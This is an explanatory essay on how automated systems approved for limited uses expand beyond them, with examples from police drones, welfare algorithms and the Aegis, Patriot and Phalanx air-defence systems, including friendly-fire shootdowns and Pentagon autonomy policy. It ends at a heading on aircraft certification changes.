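# How automated systems approved for a limited use come to be used for more

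## What a limited approval fixes and how a system can outgrow it

Public bodies usually approve an automated system for a limited use. A navy accepts a weapon that may fire by itself at incoming missiles, a city council lets its police fly drones in emergencies, a court adopts a risk score for one kind of decision, and a defence ministry buys an AI model under a contract that rules some uses out. Over the following years the use often widens. Sometimes a legislature or a regulator votes for the wider use in public. Sometimes nobody decides to widen it, and operators give the system new work one case at a time, a process that writers on technology and law call function creep.

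Wider use is not wrong in itself. A drone that police bought to find lost hikers can also find people on the roof of a flooded house, and few residents would want police to withhold it. The important questions are whether someone with the authority to approve the wider use did so, and whether the people it affects could find out. Answering them requires a record of the approved scope, meaning the conditions under which a body authorized the system: its purpose, the targets or people it may be used on, the place, the operating mode, the users, the data, the duration and the human role.

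### The conditions in an approval

In an invented example, a town council allows the police to fly a drone only to search for missing people. The table lists the eight conditions of a careful resolution and, for each, a change that leaves the other seven unaffected.

| Condition | What the council approved | A change to that condition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding missing people | Officers also use the flights to look for illegal campfires |
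| People | Anyone whom family or carers report missing | The force counts people who skipped a court date as "missing" |
| Place | Woods and riverbanks outside the town | Streets and back gardens |
| Operating mode | A pilot steers by hand | The drone flies a programmed search pattern |
| Users | Four trained officers of the town's police | A neighbouring force borrows the drone |
| Data | Live video, no recording | The force keeps the video for a year |
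| Duration | A twelve-month trial | Flights go on in the thirteenth month |
| Human role | An officer studies the video and decides where to send searchers | Software flags a figure and a team sets out unprompted |

Seven of the eight changes do not change the system's stated purpose. After any of these seven, the police chief could tell residents, more or less truthfully, that the drone still only looks for missing people. A one-line statement of purpose is therefore a poor record of what someone approved.

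Some of these conditions have technical names in particular fields. Engineers of driverless cars call the conditions in which they designed a system to work, such as roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain. For weapons, an important condition is the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, a weapon recommends an engagement but fires only if a person approves; in automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets preset conditions unless a person stops it. An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends an authorization unless somebody renews it. Off-label use, a term from medicine, means using a tool for a decision or a population for which nobody designed or validated it. In the town, an example would be counting heads at a football match with software that picks out a lone walker on a hillside.

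The human role can change even when the rules stay the same. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. After a month in which the software was always right, the officer may stop looking closely, though the resolution will still describe a human decision. Green's 2022 review of forty-one policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms found that such oversight often fails to give anyone meaningful control, and the person checking the output may end up lending it legitimacy (cited in Dedyaev, *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, 2026).

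Real approvals also consist of separate conditions. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter duties for riskier systems, bans police from using live cameras to identify people in public by their faces or other bodily features, with some exceptions. Where national law allows an exception, Article 5 requires "temporal, geographic and personal limitations", which limit how long, where and on whom the system is used. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if the system identifies people remotely, works in real time, watches a publicly accessible space and serves law enforcement. If a police force runs the same search on last week's recordings, the system is no longer working in real time and the ban does not apply, though other rules may still apply.

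Sometimes a system's provider, rather than the body that approves it, sets the baseline. Article 3 of the same Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider that describes its system's use broadly therefore starts with a broad baseline, which can include uses that would look like expansion elsewhere.

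A system can also change while its approval stays the same. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) imagines a hospital triage program whose maker retrains it overnight for about a month after an outbreak changes the mix of patients. Meanwhile, hospital engineers make their own modifications. The maker insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians want a full new assessment. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification". Under Ferrario's more detailed criterion, a system stays the same only if it keeps its function, its list of requirements for working properly, and the degree to which it meets them. The triage program meets this criterion only if its documentation provided for the changes in advance and its overall performance did not fall. Read literally, the criterion is very strict, since any fall in overall performance would make the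 program a new system, but it forces the maker to write down what was approved. Ferrario therefore recommends more precise, testable statements of intended purpose.

### Creep or innovation

People usually call new uses for old tools innovation. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, asked why some expansions are instead called function creep, a pejorative term. He observed that hundreds of publications a year were using the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the proper activity of a system that processes data.

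In this definition, a system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do. A transformative change gives the system a different kind of work rather than more of the same, and the change is imperceptible in that it passes for an ordinary one. In a longer summary of the argument, Koops writes that creep differs from innovation because nobody has sufficiently acknowledged that the change is transformative and therefore needs discussion. The new use is contestable because that discussion has not taken place.

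In the town, searching for lost children as well as lost hikers is still the same kind of use. But suppose a child goes missing at a fair and the drone finds her. The police then fly it over every fair in case it happens again, then over every large crowd, and a year later they are filming a demonstration. Each step is small, but watching who attends a protest is a different activity from looking for a child. By Koops's account, a resident who calls this "creep" is pointing out that what looked like a steady extension of the original use has changed direction, and is asking for the debate that never happened. He places the idea close to ratchet effects, in which each step is easier to take than to undo, and to reverse adaptation, in which people fit their aims to the tools they already have.

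Koops had data-processing systems in mind. Function creep can be defined slightly more widely, to cover weapons and aircraft as well, as a gradual change in the use of a system that alters its character without an open decision. Mission creep occurs when an organization's task widens beyond the original goal, and the organization often uses its existing tools for the new work. If the council asks the police to check on elderly residents who live alone, and the officers use the drone, the council has widened the mission and may never have thought about the drone.

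In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that function creep is the normal way algorithmic systems work, because designers build them to be repurposed and this flexibility is one of their core features. He therefore rejects the idea that a system has a fixed function that something later disturbs. Treating each case as an exception suggests that somebody had the system under control until then. On his account, calling something function creep mostly shows who got to define the "correct" use.

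Kornweitz is equally doubtful of the usual remedy, purpose limitation, which is a rule that data or a system may serve only stated purposes. For example, the European Union's data protection regulation lets organizations collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later processing incompatible with them. He argues that nobody is sure what counts as incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the rule. Two legal scholars, Fantin and Vogiatzoglou, proposed building the limit into police software, so that it stops when a use is doubtful and waits for a person to approve it. Kornweitz points out that stopping the system can hurt people too, such as those waiting for it to issue their documents.

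His main example is the United Nations World Food Programme, which registers aid recipients in a biometric database. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The Programme said Palantir had no access to that database, but the possibility of a new use was enough to put people in danger.

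Most of Koops's account still holds, because his definition does not depend on creep being rare. If repurposing is routine, whoever approves a system should expect it and write a more detailed approval. Whether the council allowed the police to film a march does not depend on what a drone is able to film. The harm in the Syrian case was real, but it came from a feared use, so there was no expansion to classify. Kornweitz's question about who defined the purpose is harder to dismiss, particularly when the vendor defined it.

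### Depth, breadth and safeguards

A system can come to "do more" through different kinds of change, which need different responses. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), an essay drawing on decades of Swedish surveillance law, the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi distinguishes three axes of change. Depth is how detailed a picture surveillance gives of a person. Breadth is the range of individuals, groups or phenomena that it may cover. The third axis is the strength of the safeguards against abuse.

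Most discussion of creep concerns breadth, as when the town's drone goes from searching for missing people to searching for suspects. But depth can grow without any change in rules or habits. If the police install a better camera, flights that once showed a figure in a field can show the person's face and what they are reading. Naarttijärvi calls this a change in affordances, or what a technology makes possible. Such a change can make the reasoning behind an approval outdated. Swedish legislators, for example, kept reusing a landline-era privacy analysis of telephone records, almost word for word, after mobile phones had turned those records into a log of a person's movements.

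A safeguard rollback weakens the conditions attached to a power while its stated purpose stays the same. In Naarttijärvi's account, a government typically wins support for a contested power by attaching strict limits. An evaluation later finds that the power achieves little because of those limits, so the legislature loosens them. In the town, the council might first require an inspector's signature before each flight, then drop the requirement after hearing that getting the signature takes forty minutes while a child is in the river. That may well be the right decision, but residents who accepted the drone because of the signature no longer have that safeguard. Naarttijärvi expects such changes to draw little public attention because they are intricate and legally technical.

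### Who decided, and how openly

Four facts are enough to classify most cases: what the original text allowed, what people later did with the system, who decided on the change, and whether the body that set the limit, or one above it, openly approved. If the council debates and votes to add demonstrations to the drone resolution, flying the drone over a demonstration is an authorized extension, even if many residents dislike it. If sergeants start using the drone at fairs and markets and gradually move on to demonstrations, it is function creep. If the chief simply orders the flight against the terms of the resolution, it is a direct breach of the rule rather than function creep. A safeguard rollback can happen openly, through a vote, or quietly, when officers stop filling in a form, so the question of approval applies to it separately.

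The third and fourth facts diverge more often than one might expect. A police chief's signed memorandum is a decision, but the council set the limit. A council that learns of the new flights and renews the drone budget without comment has tolerated them but not openly approved them. A body with full authority can also widen a limit without mentioning the system. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a Chinese identity scheme for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), raises this problem for the power to trace who is behind an agent. A tracing power meant for serious crime might spread to administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Requiring legal process for each trace helps only while the list of admissible legal grounds stays narrow.

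When an approval is vague, comparing it with later use can't show whether the system has outgrown it. If the council had approved the drone "for public safety", almost any later flight would be covered, and anyone who objected would have to object to the original vote.

Even with a precise text, the comparison needs dates. Dedyaev studied six algorithmic systems in American state and county welfare agencies, recording each at two or three points tied to documented events such as a statute, a court ruling or an audit. New York's system for detecting unemployment fraud began as a crisis measure in 2020 and became permanent infrastructure without any outside pressure, which a record from a single date would not show. His work also shows that the four facts are incomplete. Some systems both help and police people from the start, so they never leave their stated purpose even when the balance between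 the two changes. Dedyaev tracks that balance by asking whether the state or the wrongly flagged person bears the burden of a false alarm. A comparison of texts and uses can miss a shift in that burden.

### Limits that somebody tried to cross

Suppose the council's resolution also forbids arming the drone, and ten years later the drone is still unarmed. If no officer ever wanted a weapon on it, the ban has made no difference. In *Is legality political?*, the legal theorist Frederick Schauer distinguished between an official who acts because of a law and one whose conduct happens to match it. In *Should Officials Obey the Law?*, he added that a duty to obey has "real bite" only when the law commands what the official thinks wrong or forbids what the official thinks right. In *When and How (If at All) Does Law Constrain Official Action?* (2010), he offered a hypothesis for empirical work: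 officials rarely obey a law just because it is the law, and rarely suffer politically for illegal acts that carry no sanction when their constituents like the result. If he is even partly right, years of conduct within a limit are weak evidence that the limit constrained anyone.

Political scientists have a related rule for choosing cases. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) advise anyone explaining revolutions or wars to compare them only with cases where a revolution or war was possible but did not happen. Dedyaev applies the principle to a Los Angeles County program that uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness. The program had all the usual conditions for a slide from help towards control: pooled data from several agencies, a strained budget and a politically charged subject. The slide did not happen, which suggests that it is avoidable.

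To judge a safeguard, though, it isn't enough to know that expansion was possible. A limit has been tested only if someone with the power or means to cross it has tried to. The Los Angeles program could have expanded and did not, but it's unclear whether a particular rule stopped it or the managers simply had no wish to expand. In the town, useful evidence would be a lasting refusal when the chief asks for the drone at a demonstration, or software that keeps the drone grounded when a pilot enters the coordinates. This standard misses any limit so forbidding that nobody challenges it, though such a limit may be the best kind.

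The surviving record is also lopsided. Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news reports. As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, an event enters a database only if someone detects the harm, attributes it to an AI system, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and finds it within scope. This process favours acute, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims and mostly misses slow, diffuse ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that harms that build up slowly rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report. Function creep is slow by definition, so its harms are likely to be missed too. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn that accumulated reports typically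 reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

Limits that hold are documented even less. The AI Incident Database, one of the two that Mengesha and colleagues used, had 1,460 entries when they wrote. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, which leaves out a council's refusal of a request to film a march. Dedyaev reports a similar bias in his own material, where disputed changes are better documented. A collection of known cases will therefore contain more expansions than held limits, whatever the true proportions are. It also cannot yield a rate, because that would require a count of all limited approvals, including those nobody wrote about. Held limits are recorded mainly in refused requests, lost votes, court orders and contract disputes, and those records favour limits that people fought over in public.

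## Automatic firing modes in air defence: Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

An air defence weapon usually arrives with its most automatic mode already installed. A crew that has approved every shot can let the weapon fire by itself by changing a setting, without new equipment, a new contract or a new law. Only guidance, training and habit hold the crew back. Armed forces publish little about these restraints, but investigators described the settings in some detail after some of these weapons killed friendly pilots or airline passengers.

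Three American air defence systems have long service records. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, links radar, computers and missiles to protect a group of ships. Patriot is a US Army system with a radar, a control station and mobile missile launchers. Phalanx is a fast-firing gun with its own radar. Navies mount it on ships to shoot at missiles that other defences have missed.

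### How crews set the conditions

Crews make many of their decisions before any target appears. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, described the sequence for a related system that the US Navy fits to ships without Aegis. Operators first enter the rules for semi-automatic and automatic engagement, called "doctrine". The ship's sensors then search the sky and combine their measurements into tracks, which are running estimates of where each object is and where it is heading. The computer evaluates each track, assigns a weapon and works out how to aim it, while the operators watch. In Whitely's example, officers enter the doctrine early in the evening, using their commander's instructions and what they know of the threat. Hours later, an aircraft leaves the commercial traffic and launches missiles. Its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to hostile,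 and the officers fire first in semi-automatic mode and then in automatic.

A crew might, in a hypothetical case, set a rule that matches any track coming from the north-west, within twenty kilometres, below three hundred metres and faster than 250 metres a second, unless it answers a friendly identification signal. In semi-automatic mode a match only produces a recommendation, while in automatic mode it starts the firing sequence. Both modes rely on the crew's idea of what an attack looks like, but in automatic mode the crew settled on that idea hours earlier, without seeing the actual target, and a rule that is slightly too broad can match a friendly aircraft.

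Paul Scharre, who played a leading part in writing Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, lists four Aegis settings in his 2018 book *Army of None*: manual, semi-auto, "auto SM" and "auto-special". Each automates more of the work of preparing a shot, but only auto-special fires without a further human action. A crew can apply different settings to different threats, so a ship might use auto-special for fast, low missiles and require approval for everything else. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper written by a serving commander, also mentions the Fire Inhibit Switch, a physical key that disables the missile launchers when someone turns it off.

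### Patriot's inherited automatic mode

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how Patriot crews came to rely on automatic fire. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. He once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer replied that they had adapted it from Safeguard, a missile defence system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s.

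Once someone gave the order to start, Safeguard's computers controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a weapon meant to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operated lower, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace, where its software was more likely to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

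Some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be Patriot's normal mode, but Hawley found in his early studies that the engagement software was too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed crews in its tactical guidance not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency. The equipment could therefore do more than the Army had approved, and only the guidance set the limit.

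From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that ability in automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley, though not enthusiastic about automatic operation, accepts the reason, which is that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. How well Patriot worked is disputed. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that officials claimed it destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, while a congressional report put the overall figure below 9 per cent.

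Engineers had designed Patriot to move often and to run for only hours at a stretch, but during the war a battery also ran for days, though nobody had decided that this was safe. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) reprinted government auditors' conclusion that the local battery had failed to track the missile because of a software problem. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and a tenth has no exact value in binary, so each conversion lost a tiny fraction. After about a hundred hours of continuous running, the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

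### Reliance after 1991

Hawley heard several anecdotes of near misses on friendly aircraft in 1991, but none ended in a shootdown, and the Army came home very pleased with Patriot. In his words, "Self-congratulation led to complacency", which led to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a working paper on what researchers already knew about people supervising automated systems. He urged the Army's system and training developers to be careful, but they were not persuaded. Over the following years the Army put less experienced soldiers into Patriot crews and gave them less training.

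His account calls for some caution because it shows him to have been right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reached a similar judgment about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

According to the board, Patriot's assigned role in that invasion was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. Over the next few weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, both times because the system had labelled something as a permitted target.

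### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, describes how the Patriot system mistook the aircraft for a missile. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. The Tornado's descent fitted the profile of an anti-radiation missile, and its transponder did not reply, probably because its power had failed without any warning in the cockpit. A symbol on the battery's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at the battery's crew.

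The inquiry board thought the matching conditions were far too loose, because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring unit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

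Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in. Hawley implies that it was firing automatically. He writes that both shootdowns had been waiting to happen since crews first switched to automatic, and that after the Tornado was shot down the system could "remain in automatic engagement mode" with an extra precaution. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) states that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that the operator approved the engagement.

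The official accounts fit Scharre's version better. The British board wrote that the crew launched the missile and had time to decide whether to fire. US Central Command likewise concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British summary calls the battery's operation "autonomous" in the sense that the battery was cut off from its headquarters.

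If Scharre is right, the Tornado shootdown was a case of automation bias. A person approved the shot, as the rules required, but added almost nothing to the computer's judgment. The Army had taught its crews to defer in this way, so the bias was more than a general human weakness. The British board noted that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Army investigators later criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question".

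### The F/A-18 and the numbers

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the screens showed a false ballistic missile, which investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". By Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so launchers made ready would fire without a further order.

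The first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight, looked for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. Scharre considers this possible but says the true reason is unclear. The pilot died. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch, which Hawley thought unfair. The precaution was improvised and depended on everybody remembering which mode the batteries were in.

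Patriot fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Army investigators called that rate, 18 per cent, "unacceptable". The Defense Science Board instead considered how many chances there were for such a mistake. About 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so a battery could have mistaken a friend for an enemy on millions of occasions, and even a tiny error rate would produce a tragedy. Across all those flights, the risk to any one pilot was low. But the 18 per cent figure is more useful for deciding how far to trust a recommendation to fire, because it counts only the cases in which Patriot fired.

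The Army still had reasons to be pleased with the system. The board rated eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no Iraqi ballistic missile caused coalition losses. But the board complained that the largely automatic protocol, which designers had chosen for heavy missile attacks, did not fit this campaign. In thirty days there were nine missiles to engage, and over 4,000 friendly flights for each one.

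Patriot's use changed in several ways. The Army openly developed the missile-defence upgrades, so Scuds were an authorized addition to its targets, and automatic mode came with that addition. The later drift into trusting the screen in general looks more like function creep. Hawley describes beliefs that spread through training and command climate, and he names no order that replaced the 1984 guidance. The Army had built Patriot to shoot at aircraft, but its assignment in the 2003 invasion did not include them. When software labels an aircraft as a missile, the system can fire at a target outside such a limit without anyone having decided to allow it.

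### Who may fire

Patriot units belong to the Army but operate under Air Force control. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, Hawley writes, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required crews to get specific permission from its controlling authority for each engagement. This was an open decision by a body above the battery, and it sharply narrowed the system's scope. Hawley thinks the rule was too strict to be practical, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could obtain permission. The restriction was not tested during the rest of the invasion, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

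Hawley wrote in January 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. Bode and Watts described them as continuing in 2021, but they relied on Hawley, so the first-hand evidence ends in 2017.

The Army also changed the chain of command to add checks before firing, and began teaching crews to question the system's labels. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley disagreed a year later. He said that training was hardly any longer, that soldiers still moved on before they were truly proficient, and that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the planned scenario. He had come to doubt that people can reliably supervise such a system. He argued that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whichever mode the crew selects.

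### Phalanx: more targets, and more approval for some of them

Navies bought Phalanx to shoot down one kind of target, the anti-ship missile. In 1967 Egyptian boats armed with Soviet missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, and Western navies realized that a missile flying just above the waves could leave a ship's crew almost no time to respond. Phalanx entered US service around 1980. Its radar searches for and tracks the incoming missile, and follows the gun's shells to correct the aim. In automatic mode the whole sequence, including firing, runs without human action. By 2017 the manufacturer had built more than 850 of the guns for over twenty countries.

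The Navy later upgraded the gun with a thermal camera so that it could also be used against small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. The same upgrade increased the human role for these targets, which an operator identifies on a screen and fires at manually, because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is greater and there is usually more time.

The US military also put the Phalanx gun on trailers to protect bases in Iraq and elsewhere from rockets, artillery and mortar shells, in a system called C-RAM. Scharre uses C-RAM as his model of a sensible division of labour between person and computer. The computer tracks friendly aircraft and automatically creates "do not engage" sectors around them, more accurately than a person could. A person must then confirm that each target is a rocket or a mortar shell, and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, before the gun may fire. In January 2022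 a C-RAM gun near Baghdad airport shot down two armed drones, a kind of target that hardly existed when engineers designed Phalanx.

In 1989 the Phalanx gun on USS *El Paso* destroyed a practice drone, fired again at the falling wreckage and hit another American ship, killing an officer. In 1991 the Phalanx on USS *Jarrett* fired at chaff, the metallic strips that ships release to confuse missiles, and some of its shells struck the battleship *Missouri*. In both cases the gun fired at something that met its conditions for a target. But in 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target because an officer gave the order to fire too soon.

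Leaving the gun off can also be dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet for about an hour, and the captain had decided not to engage it. The ship's Phalanx stayed in standby and never fired. Whitely concluded that a ship needs "instant response, even though not at war". The attack is the strongest real example in favour of keeping automatic defences switched on, though a crew that expected no attack might have left any weapon idle.

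### Aegis and the decisions of its crews

After the attack on the USS *Stark*, the United States loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf, giving captains more freedom to fire first if they believed they were under threat. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar, and all 290 people on board died.

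Bode and Watts's account of the Navy's inquiry separates the crew's decisions from the automation. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly and showed it climbing. It could not distinguish between types of aircraft, a task its designers had left to human judgment. Investigators concluded that the system had "performed as designed". The crew misread the display and told the captain that the aircraft was descending, and a senior officer who could have checked did not. The crew also took the airliner's radio silence as a sign of hostility, although its pilot was probably not listening to the channels the ship was using.

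The automation did contribute in one way. Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, to match the one a nearby frigate had given it, and 4474 went to a Navy jet landing on a carrier elsewhere. Rogers did not know about the change. The frigate, USS *Sides*, had no Aegis but was receiving the same radar data, and its captain did not fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. After a seven-year research project, the Navy redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. Bode and Watts argue that blaming "human error" distracts from a design that set the crew up to fail. That is partly fair, though the crew of the *Sides* read the same data correctly.

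The *Vincennes* shootdown is poor evidence about automatic firing because an officer made the decision to fire, as the rules required. That decision was wrong even though the screen showed the aircraft's correct altitude.

An officer also made the decision to fire in the most recent case. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Investigators faulted the captain's decision and said the combat team had a poor picture of what was in the air around the ship, after trouble with identification and data-sharing equipment and too little training with the rest of the carrier group.

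Public evidence suggests that Aegis's auto-special mode has remained exceptional in peacetime. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional scene in which a destroyer's Aegis is set to require an operator's permission, and she calls this standard procedure for a navy used to "disciplined restraint". Wartime practice is harder to judge. Bode and Watts point out that rules of engagement are mostly opaque and change often, so the existence of an automatic mode does not show that anyone uses it. Aegis, which gained a defence against ballistic missiles in 2005, now faces the same pressure that brought Patriot's automatic mode into use.

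### Does speed require automation?

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least sixty countries have operated. They recorded each system's automated functions, upgrades and reaction time, and how many targets it can handle at once. Many of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. They doubt that anyone can weigh a decision in that time, let alone reverse it. They argue that successive upgrades have moved operators from controlling these weapons to watching them, and that no government has openly said this is acceptable.

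Their larger claim is that the practice has become an unspoken norm. They argue that dozens of armed forces now treat brief supervision as enough human control, which undercuts diplomats at the United Nations who are trying to agree on a stricter standard for autonomous weapons. This is close to what Koops meant by function creep, but on an international scale. One of their examples gives the claim some support. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control.

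The catalogue is better evidence of what the systems can do than of how people use them. Bode and Watts acknowledge that much of it comes from manufacturers' marketing and press reports, and they chose some systems because those systems had shot down airliners. The firing mode in those shootdowns is often unknown. They think the Iranian crew that destroyed a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software was unlikely to confuse the two. The reduced human role in automatic mode is well documented. It is plausible that this reduced role has spread through everyday practice, but Bode and Watts have no count of how often crews select automatic mode.

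People who have to defend ships and bases take the other side. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, argued in 2019 that at current speeds there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. In Montgomery's fictional scene, missiles sink the destroyer near a Chinese-held reef because the crew has under five seconds to react and the system is waiting for permission. She believes policy-makers who insist on human judgment have relied on outdated assumptions about how much time crews will have. She also warns that a crew used to peacetime caution may be unable to trust the machine when their lives depend on it. Even Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

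The two sides mostly have different targets in mind. Against a supersonic missile that has just crossed the horizon, requiring approval before firing may mean not firing at all. The *Vincennes*, however, had about four minutes to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's crew was dead three minutes after Patriot first classified the aircraft as a missile, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, and the battery could have waited during the minute it had to decide. Speed justifies automatic fire against some targets in some conditions, and an approval could specify the type of missile, the size of the raid and a sector with no friendly aircraft in it. The Army's mistake with Patriot was to let a mode suited to a missile barrage become the normal setting when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

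Keeping a person involved can also limit the damage after a mistake. Scharre points out that once a Patriot had hit a friendly aircraft, its crew could stop. The Tornado was shot down because of a broad matching rule combined with a silent transponder. With so many flights, the same fault could easily have recurred, and a battery that nobody could halt might have kept firing until it ran out of missiles. Within days of the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar.

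### What Directive 3000.09 exempts

American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley reports that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, and that developers and commanders considered the requirement met as long as somebody was sitting at the console. The Pentagon's current policy, Directive 3000.09, is more specific. Issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them.

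The directive exempts the main uses of Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot from that senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks too fast or too numerous to counter manually. The targets must be equipment rather than people, but a Tornado counts as equipment even with its two crew aboard. The 2023 revision added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and the requirement of human judgment still applies. The exemption largely accepts the argument from speed, but it only describes what a weapon is for and leaves the decision of when to switch to automatic to commanders and their rules of engagement.

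Under the 2023 text, a new variant of a weapon that has passed senior review needs another review only if it differs substantially from the approved version in its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or the countermeasures an enemy might use. Engineers must also repeat safety tests when they change a system after its initial operational testing. Under these rules, an exempt gun would need senior approval before anyone could set it to fire automatically at people.

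The triggers concern the weapon and its intended use. If Patriot had needed senior review, they would probably have caught a change like its move from targeting aircraft to targeting ballistic missiles. They would be much less likely to catch the change in the Army after 1991, when crews with less training came to trust a mode that had been in the system since 1984.

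## Design changes after certification: aircraft, medical software and driverless cars

Like the Pentagon with its autonomous weapons, civil regulators require a new review of airliners, medical devices and some driverless cars when a change is large enough. The review depends on somebody recognizing that the change is large, and that person often works for the company making it. When the US Navy upgraded the Phalanx gun to fire at new targets, it also gave operators more control over firing at them. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, let a piece of flight software on the 737 MAX airliner move the tail four times as far, added no new check on the software, and left the regulator with safety documents that described the older version.

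### A correction for one manoeuvre

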